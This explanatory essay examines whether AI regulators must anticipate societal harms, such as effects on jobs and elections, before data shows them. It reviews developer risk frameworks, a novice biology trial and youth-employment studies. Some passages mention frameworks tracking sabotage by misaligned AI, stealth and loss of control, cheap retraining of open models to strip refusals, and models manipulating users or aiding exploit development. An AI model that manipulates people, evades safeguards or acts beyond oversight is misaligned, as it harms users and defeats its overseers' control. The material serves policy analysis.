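# Whether regulators have a duty to foresee societal risks from frontier AI before those risks can be measured

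## What it means to ask whether regulators must foresee harm

Several governments have set up public bodies to test or supervise the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Like the companies that build the models, these bodies look mainly for a few dangers, chiefly cyberattacks and biological weapons. A separate and disputed question is whether public authorities must also look ahead to harms to society at large, such as harms to employment or elections. The question is hardest when tests find little danger and no statistics yet show the harm. It involves law, ethics and the theory of how to make decisions with poor information.

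Suppose a developer gives a government testing institute access to a new model before release. The institute's staff test whether the model can break into a simulated company network and whether it gives a novice real help with a pathogen, and they rate it low on both. The model is also cheap, writes competent office prose in forty languages and holds long, persuasive conversations. A national election is four months away. Officials must decide whether to assign people to study how the model may affect clerical jobs or the campaign, or to end their review. Nobody can show them a lost job or a swayed vote, because the model has not been released yet.

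The case is hypothetical, and its premise is no longer realistic for the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat a cyber test that Britain's testing institute had hoped to use for several months, according to Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*, a Turkish news report of December 2026. Weaker models could still score low on both counts, and the list of dangers remains short. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), describes the companies and the American and British institutes as concerned mainly with biological, chemical and cyber risk. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, as summarised in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, so it touches on elections but not employment.

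### Models, authorities and kinds of harm

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do varied tasks, such as writing code, summarising a contract and tutoring a child. A frontier model in 2024 may be unremarkable two years later. An oversight authority is a public body that supervises AI. Some are regulators, which can compel a developer to act, and others are testing institutes, which may only be able to advise.

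Societal risk is possible harm to shared conditions such as employment, public debate, personal autonomy or the balance of power. Investigators can identify the patients who suffered when a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. But if millions of people begin to form their political opinions in conversation with the same few models, there are no individual victims to identify, and the change may not be harmful.

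The related term "systemic risk" has two meanings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, including risks to labour markets and human autonomy. They note that the European Union's AI Act instead uses the term for "risks of large-scale harm" from general-purpose models. Using "societal risk" for the first meaning avoids confusion and reserves "systemic risk" for the legal one.

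A harm is measurable when there is enough data to estimate its size and distinguish it from the effects of other causes. Signs of a harm can appear before then. Bengio and colleagues reviewed studies published before December 2025 and found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations, such as writing. An official could reasonably read those signs as the start of a large change or as a hiring slump with other causes.

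### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Risk" covers any possible harm in everyday speech, but it often has a narrower sense in decision theory, and the difference affects what a regulator can know.

Risk in the narrow sense means that the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities are well founded. A hospital that has checked a hundred thousand AI-drafted patient notes knows how often they contain an error and can estimate next month's errors, as long as neither the software nor the patients change much.

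Uncertainty means that people can name the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them. The future of office work is an example. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. Anyone can assign a probability to either outcome, but there is no long record of comparable cases to base it on.

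Ignorance means that some possible outcomes are on nobody's list. Examples are available only in hindsight, because an outcome that someone can name is no longer unknown. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly differed from those of more reliable models. A developer who had added a friendlier tone a year before the experiment would probably not have listed spreading conspiracy theories as a risk. Bengio and colleagues call dangers that nobody has yet thought of "unknown unknowns".

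Research moves these boundaries. The warm-model experiment provided a rough frequency, at least under laboratory conditions, for an outcome that few had considered. Other possibilities remain near the far end. Researchers have suggested that many small losses of individual autonomy could add up and, at some threshold, damage institutions. Bengio and colleagues call this "highly speculative" and add that empirical methods for detecting such an aggregate effect are lacking. A low rating for cyberattack does not help in assessing this sort of harm, because the rating rests on trials of defined tasks and provides no information about untested outcomes.

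### Three duties

"Regulators must foresee harm" can mean at least three things, and they ask very different amounts of an authority.

A duty to inquire is an obligation to look for possible harms and gather evidence about them. In the invented case, officials might ask the developer for figures on which occupations use the model, or survey clerical employers before the release to get a baseline for later comparison.

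A duty to prepare requires an authority to build the powers, staff and plans it would need if the harm proved real. Officials might hire labour economists, or draft a rule on automated campaign messages and hold it in reserve.

A duty to restrict is an obligation to limit development or use before anyone has shown the harm. Under this duty, the officials might delay the release until after the election or bar the model from campaign work.

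Someone can consistently accept the duty to inquire and reject the duty to restrict. Debates easily go wrong when one side says that authorities must look ahead and the other replies that nobody could justify a ban on such thin evidence, because that reply doesn't address inquiry or preparation. The two duties also burden different people. Inquiry takes up the authority's staff time and requires some disclosure from the developer, whereas restriction reduces the developer's sales and deprives the public of whatever good the model would have done.

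A regulator can fulfil any of the three duties without foreseeing harm correctly. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, which a body fulfils by making a competent effort, from an obligation of result, which it fulfils only by achieving the outcome. An authority that carefully studied clerical jobs but missed a harm to schoolchildren may still have fulfilled a reasonable duty to inquire.

### Legal and moral duties, and who could hold them

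A legal duty is one that a statute, treaty or court ruling imposes on an authority, and a court or auditor can usually hold the authority to it. A moral duty rests on reasons that apply whether or not anyone has written them down, for example that the authority has taken on the task of protecting people who cannot examine the models themselves. An authority can have one kind of duty without the other. The law may require an office to file an annual survey that no longer helps anyone, and an institute may have strong moral grounds to study how chatbots affect teenagers even if no statute mentions the subject.

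A legal power like the one in Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 permits ministers to act, but whether they *must* consider acting is a separate question. The Act enables the government to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that ministers had not used those powers by mid-October 2026.

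Legislatures, regulators and testing institutes differ in their duty to look ahead. A legislature can create authorities, give them duties and ban things. Voters may punish it for failing to act, but courts can rarely order it to pass a law, so its own duty to look ahead is mostly moral and political. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Labour government repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech but, according to Rough, has since introduced no such legislation.

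A regulator has narrower discretion and firmer obligations, since its founding law usually sets out what it may and must do. The European Commission is the main example for frontier models. Its enforcement powers under the AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary with the same title as the expert report.

Testing institutes may be the first to see a new model, but they have the least power to act on what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, and its stated purpose includes understanding the "impacts" of advanced AI as well as its capabilities. Its research extends beyond weapons and hacking to large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people. But it depends on developers' goodwill for access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models,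 minister says* describes voluntary agreements under which the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. A month earlier, the institute had written that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. If an institute has a duty to do only what it can do, it can hardly have a duty to examine a model that it cannot obtain. It could still have a duty to ask for the model, and to tell ministers if the developer refuses.

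### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The difficulty of timing is much older than frontier models. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called it the "dilemma of control". To avoid a technology's unwanted effects, a society has to know that the technology does or will do harm and be able to change it. These conditions rarely hold at the same time. In Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, Evgeny Morozov quotes Collingridge as saying that while change is easy, "the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

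Knowledge of a young technology's effects comes late because the technology has not settled into a form. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, the effects become evident only as people build the technology into products, deploy it at scale and work it into social and economic life. The technology also becomes harder to control over time, for reasons Collingridge traced through several case studies: entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and scale. Some of these are already visible in AI. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems and describe a small number of models underlying applications in healthcare, finance and education, where fixing a model after deployment disrupts whatever depends on it. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, cannot recall them.

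The fit is imperfect, though, because developers replace their models every few months, so the models themselves don't seem entrenched. The practices around them are more likely to become so. For instance, a firm that has stopped training junior staff does not get them back by changing its software supplier.

Collingridge thought authorities should concentrate on staying able to change course rather than on becoming better at prediction. He wanted them to prefer decisions that they can later reverse or correct and technologies that remain flexible. Anyone who cites him in support of a duty to foresee is therefore using only half of his argument, because the other half is closer to a duty to prepare. Scholars of innovation policy still read his work, and Genus and Stirling review it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* in light of current concerns about responsibility and accountability.

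Bengio and colleagues call the version that applies to general-purpose AI the "evidence dilemma". They write that capabilities grow quickly, whereas evidence about the dangers is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". A government may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions" if it acts too soon, but waiting for conclusive data may leave its society "vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts".

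This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the main risk of waiting is exposure to harm in the meantime rather than lost control over the technology. The report also gives more weight than he did to the drawbacks of moving early, since a bad rule can become entrenched just as a bad technology can. According to the report, the problem is acute for AI because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves the dilemma open.

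However, they trace the lack of evidence to two sources that call for different remedies. Some evidence does not exist yet, because the science is immature or the effects have not had time to occur. Other evidence is already in developers' files, but independent researchers studying how chatbots and AI companions affect users have only limited access to records of real conversations. Waiting does not solve this second problem, but an authority with the power to demand data could learn a good deal without restricting any product.

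### The main positions

Rough describes continuing disputes about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. These disputes come before any question of duty. Supporters of early action hold that authorities should act before the harm appears in statistics. Some of them appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protection before scientists have established a serious harm. An open letter described by Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in the AI safety newsletter *AISN #77* calls for such early action on near-term economic disruption.

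Sceptics first want a concrete account of how the technology would cause harm. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which criticises talk of AI catastrophe, predicts that new risks will mostly resemble old ones and require less sweeping measures than alarmed observers suppose. Advocates of a "sociotechnical" approach hold that safety depends on where and how people use a model, so testing the model alone cannot show whether it is safe. Others would use law chiefly to produce evidence, through safety evaluations, incident reports and protections for whistleblowers. Bengio and colleagues report first steps of this kind in China, the European Union and the United States, among other places. Followers of Collingridge would put less effort into predicting a model's effects on society and more into making sure that people can still change course later.

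## What a finding of low cyber and biological risk covers

The institute in the invented case rated its model low risk for cyberattack and for biological weapons. Such a rating depends on several decisions about what to test, how much effort to put into the tests and what to compare the result with. A reader cannot work out those decisions from the word "low" alone. Developers have published their own procedures. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs how the company rates and releases its models, describes each step in enough detail to follow.

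### From scenario to verdict

OpenAI begins with a threat model, a scenario of who might do harm and what they would need from the AI. For example, someone with basic technical training wants to make a known pathogen and has no expert to consult. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company similarly looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need for them. A rating therefore covers only the paths that somebody foresaw.

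Testers then measure those abilities. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and adds slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts, when it needs more evidence. The automated tests are indirect. The model answers questions about, for example, what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and testers take good answers as a sign that it could help someone make a pathogen.

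A finding of low risk depends heavily on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities. OpenAI wants them to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings, with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through long tasks). If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it also wants testers to retrain the model as an attacker might. Even then, it treats a single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because someone may later find a way to make the same model do more.

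OpenAI compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. A model is "High" for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools that existed in 2021. It is High for cyber if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. A model is "Critical" if it poses a new kind of danger, such as by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems with no human help. The baseline matters because almost any new model would look harmless beside one released three months earlier. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing with 2021, and Google DeepMind by comparing with a world without generative AI. A committee of OpenAI's leaders weighs the test scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation to management.

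OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and also during development if the model is rated Critical. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and restricting access. If another company has released a model at the same level with weaker protection, Google DeepMind counts that as a reason to think its own release adds little danger, and OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards under certain conditions.

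A developer can thus release as acceptably safe both a model that cannot help with a pathogen and one that can but refuses. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, recorded a risk level both before and after mitigation. Anyone who relies on a low rating needs to know whether it describes the model before or after mitigation, because safeguards often depend on the developer keeping the model on its own servers. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that retraining an open model to remove its refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, offers about 15,000 that people have already "uncensored". According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek will switch off its online service's protections when it tests models that it may offer for download, and permission to offer a model online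 doesn't include permission to publish its weights.

A finding of low risk is a modest claim. Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the company's thresholds. OpenAI has not used the word "low" since April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company had stopped distinguishing low from medium risk, explaining that those levels had played no part in its decisions. In public debate, "low risk" now often means "below High", which can include a model that gives a novice some help.

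A finding of low risk also covers only one version of a model. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment only if a later version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier conclusion. OpenAI ordinarily requires no further safety measures when it fine-tunes a model that was below High. This is sensible for biological risk, since making a model friendlier doesn't give it new knowledge of virology. But in the warm-model experiment, a change of tone caused errors that standard tests barely detected, and a similar update could easily be released without a new assessment.

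DeepSeek uses a different sort of scale. Inc. Russia describes three levels, which the company applies separately to each danger. Models at the lowest level trail the best open models, those at the middle level equal or beat the best open models but trail the best closed ones, and those at the top level match the best closed ones. Because the scale compares a model with its competitors, a model that DeepSeek put at the top level this year could fit the lowest level two years later without having changed. For top-level models the company must also show a margin of safety before it publishes the weights, but the red lines behind that margin rest mainly on expert judgement, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The same report cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models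 from nine leading Chinese companies. Outsiders have no rating for the other models, and it would be a mistake to assume that those models had been rated low-risk.

### Which dangers the frameworks track

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and the company must be able to measure the ability that leads there. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow decline in entry-level jobs would probably fail at least two of these criteria, because no test before release can measure it and it wouldn't be immediate. A framework with these criteria therefore leaves the decline out without anyone having judged it to be small.

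OpenAI's framework of December 2023 graded persuasion alongside cyberattack and weapons. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion, writing that many of its challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. The change is easy to miss. Sixteen months later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed harmful persuasion among the framework's areas.

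Persuasion has since returned as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act, also includes this category, and Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its framework in September 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concentrates on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

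| Framework | Weapons and cyberattack | Loss of control and automated AI research | Influence on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber | AI self-improvement; forms of autonomy as research topics | Persuasion dropped |
| OpenAI, document for regulators, May 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); cyber | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation, exploratory |
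| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological, known and novel | Sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Left to usage policy and other research |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber | Automated AI research; stealth and situational awareness | Harmful manipulation, exploratory |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Chemical and biological; cyber | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
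| EU Code of Practice, specified risks | CBRN; cyber | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |

None of these lists includes employment or the gradual loss of personal autonomy. The balance of power appears once, in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which covers systems that could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", although for now the company evaluates only research on AI itself. The lists cover manipulation in less detail than weapons. OpenAI's document for regulators sets out three tiers for cyberattack and none for manipulation. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation but expects that it may change it substantially, and it argues against costly security measures because such harms develop more slowly and society can defend itself. A low rating for manipulation would mean little until developers settle what counts as high risk.

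The frameworks also differ on how bad a harm must be. OpenAI's own framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Some frontier AI laws set much lower thresholds. Casper and his co-authors count an AI-enabled terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and he told Harvard Gazette that these figures come from definitions in such laws. OpenAI's document for regulators uses a similar formula and adds that the harm must arise "from a single incident". Anthropic doesn't tie its policy to any statutory figure. Its examples of catastrophic risk are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

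The single-incident condition excludes many harms. Suppose a model leads 3,000 employers to dismiss 40,000 clerks, each of whom loses a year's pay of $30,000. The losses total $1.2 billion, but they result from thousands of separate decisions made at different times and places, not from a single incident.

Andrew Maynard, who studies how organisations handle the risks of new technologies, calls dangers missed through such gaps "orphan risks". In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, he compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He concludes that four filters determine which dangers tend to stay in companies' own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He uses the term "safety differential" for the difference between the risks a company chooses to list and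 those regulators require it to list. His main example is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its list and restored when the law required it. He sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between.

The dated documents support Maynard's account of persuasion well. His filters are harder to verify, because he infers them from what the companies published rather than from their internal discussions. The paper is also a preprint, and he rewrote it from a draft by Fable 5, a model made by one of the companies he compares. A company can take up an orphan, as Google DeepMind did when it added manipulation to its framework. The law doesn't cover every orphan, since the legal lists in the table also omit employment.

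### How the ratings moved

Under its first framework, OpenAI rated each danger from low to critical, and its ratings for cyber and biology stayed at low or medium through 2024. Anthropic used a series of AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with stricter protections than the one before. When it revised its policy in October 2024, all its models were still under ASL-2, as *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* records. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, but that it expected this to change soon.

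Later that year OpenAI began to treat models as High for biology. These ratings were precautionary. OpenAI has since explained that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. It took the same approach to cyber at the next level, Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a coming model, Astra. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber. In November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists whose predecessor it had rated High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system,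 588 of them previously unknown.

The rules for what follows from a risk rating have also been changing. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development at a Critical rating until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 it paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

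The premise that tests find little cyber or biological danger therefore no longer holds for every leading model. It holds for models from 2024 and earlier, and can still hold for models behind the frontier. It is false for cyber danger from GPT-6 Astra, according to the developer's assessment. Biology is less clear, because a precautionary High rating means only that the testers could no longer rule out the danger.

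### What a biology trial could and could not exclude

Ruling it out is hard even with a well-designed experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants received no biology teaching or protocol, so they had to work out how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce virus particles, the core steps in making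 a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36 per cent of the time.

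Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the group with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. At almost every intermediate step, the group with AI also had a higher success rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five laboratory tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

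The trial is evidence against the idea that AI models of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent virologists. Specialists and practised forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish, so they overestimated both the novices and the models. But the trial could overstate or understate the danger outside the laboratory. A real attempt would be harder because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. However, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and a determined attacker might use the tools better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also didn't test experts, who can judge a model's suggestions and may gain more from them, and the models are now more than a year old.

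### From low now to low later

It is reasonable to expect a low rating for one fixed model to hold for a few months. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that should flag a model before it can reach a critical level unnoticed between assessments. Attackers may find better scaffolding for an old model, but defenders also use that time to fix software. Mozilla, for example, has begun to release fixes for the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox, and an old model will find fewer flaws in the repaired software.

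A low risk rating for current models has been a poor guide to the models that come next. OpenAI issued its first Critical rating less than seventeen months after stating that none of its models could pose severe cyber risks. That is one company and one danger, so it doesn't prove that every low rating will rise. But developers plan for ratings to expire. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that don't exist when the company writes the rules but could emerge rapidly. When Anthropic wrote the first version in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. To prepare for such changes, Anthropic made if-then commitments, which require certain safeguards once a model passes a given capability level.

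Models behind the frontier pose the same problem after a delay. Casper estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by about six months, and he expected an open model with the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. If the lag is as short as he thinks, an authority that gives the best open model a low risk rating has some months to prepare.

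### From low in two categories to low overall

Abilities in different fields tend to improve together, so a model that is poor at both hacking and virology is probably weaker than the leading models at many other things. Its low risk ratings are therefore some indirect evidence that it will also do less to disrupt office work or elections.

This reasoning works only if the ratings are low because the model lacks the ability. A model whose filters stop it from discussing pathogens may still draft contracts as well as any other, and an official cannot infer from the filters what will happen to the people who used to do that work. Effects on society also depend on things that a capability test does not measure, such as price, number of users and product design. A chatbot of modest ability that acts as a companion to fifty million teenagers could affect personal autonomy more than a far more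 capable model that only a few laboratories can afford.

Developers could widen the tests, and they have started to do so for manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that Google was developing tests with human participants. In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) published in March 2026, researchers randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI, a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, or a model with such an instruction. They measured participants' attitudes before and after, as well as their behavior. At least one societal risk is therefore partly testable before release. If a company leaves manipulation out on the grounds that nobody can measure it, the reason may be that the company has invested little in measuring it.

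OpenAI, by contrast, argues that many manipulation risks call for monitoring after release instead of tests before it. An experiment before release can measure how far a conversation moves one person on one day. It can't show how a country's politics changes when much of the electorate talks to the same model every week, because neither the participants nor the people they talk to have had a year of those conversations yet.

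## Why harms to society show up late in the data

Even after a year of those conversations, a change in a country's politics might not appear in any statistic. A harm to society can exist long before anyone can measure it, for at least five reasons.

### Five causes of delay

People take up a new technology slowly, and organisations take longer still to rearrange their work around it. A law firm may buy an AI research tool one year, let its lawyers use it on real cases the next, and only then cut its intake of trainees. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which Americans used AI at work widely enough for economists to detect an effect on new graduates. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than three years earlier.

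Some harms are small for each person but large in total. Suppose a shopping assistant steers ten million households into spending an extra £2 a month. Together they lose £240 million a year, but nobody complains because £2 is lost in the normal monthly variation in a household's spending.

Researchers usually measure a product's effects by comparing people who use it with similar people who don't. But a popular chatbot may also affect people who don't use it. A teenager who never opens one still has classmates who do, reads posts that it wrote and sits exams that teachers have redesigned because of it. Comparisons between firms have a similar problem. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note that firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may differ from other firms to begin with, and that adoption can affect the rest of the market. If a translation agency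 uses AI to undercut a rival and the rival lays off staff, comparing the two will make AI look good for employment.

Other possible causes also change at the same time. American interest rates began to rise eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and companies were still settling into remote work after the pandemic. Either change could have reduced the hiring of young office workers. In the euro area, youth unemployment stood at 15.1 per cent in early 2026, 0.6 points above its 2023 average. But *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank does not think there is enough evidence yet to blame generative AI or remote work specifically.

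Finally, some effects begin only once use is widespread. Someone whom a hiring model unfairly rejects can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses it, but may find no work at all if every employer does. A trial at one firm would accurately show little harm, but would be a poor guide to the effects of universal use. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more extreme version, in which small disruptions accumulate and weaken a society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

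### How many people a study needs

Statisticians can work out how large a study must be to detect an effect of a given size. Suppose that 5.0 per cent of young workers would be unemployed without AI and 5.5 per cent are unemployed with it, and that researchers have found a group that AI affects and a comparable group that it doesn't. A common rule of thumb is

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where n is the number of people in each group, p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The rule builds in two conventions. If AI has no effect, the study should wrongly report one only 5 per cent of the time (the "5 per cent level"). If the effect is real, the study should detect it 80 per cent of the time ("80 per cent power").

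The 16 follows from those conventions. By chance alone, the measured difference between the groups varies with a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n). A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. For 80 per cent of studies to reach significance, the true difference, d, must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives 15.7p(1 − p)/d², and statisticians round the 15.7 up to 16.

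In the example, p is 0.0525 and d is 0.005, so researchers need about 32,000 people in each group. If only a fifth of the exposed group uses the system, unemployment among users still rises by half a point, but the average for the whole group rises by only 0.1 point, to 5.1 per cent. The study then needs about 770,000 people in each group, roughly 25 times as many, because d is one fifth as large and the formula squares it.

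Researchers who know which people use the system can avoid the dilution by studying only those people, though users may differ from non-users in other ways. The formula also assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike. If they aren't, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

### Employment of young workers

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, but fewer than one in ten are aged 22 to 25. That is too few for the example, which requires 770,000 young workers per group, but enough to detect larger effects.

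Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread loss of jobs across all ages. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks language models can best take on. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs, up from a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

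This gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. A drop in hiring is harder to notice than layoffs, because graduates can't identify the jobs that firms decided not to advertise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused them. They also compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other ways in which the occupations differ:

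| Adjustment | Relative change in employment, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

With all three adjustments, the 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, which includes zero. Whether the adjustment for education is appropriate depends on why graduates did badly. If AI is best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. If the cause was something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is nearer the truth. More months of the same data won't show which explanation is right.

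Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, which suggests AI is not the whole explanation. But they were back at their usual relative position by late 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years. A return to normal would not explain that later decline. The size of the gap is also uncertain outside ADP's clients. For 2022 to 2024, a national Census Bureau survey shows a gap of 2.2 points, with a range that includes zero, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The two sources nearly agree about professional, information and financial services and disagree most about education, health and public administration.

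*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) offers the main rival explanation, which is that remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers have less reason to hire them. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Software developers rank near the top for both, electricians and janitors rank near the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In separate estimates, a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimate the two effects together, the effect of remote work remains, but that of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.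 They do not rule out strong effects of AI elsewhere in the labour market or at a later date.

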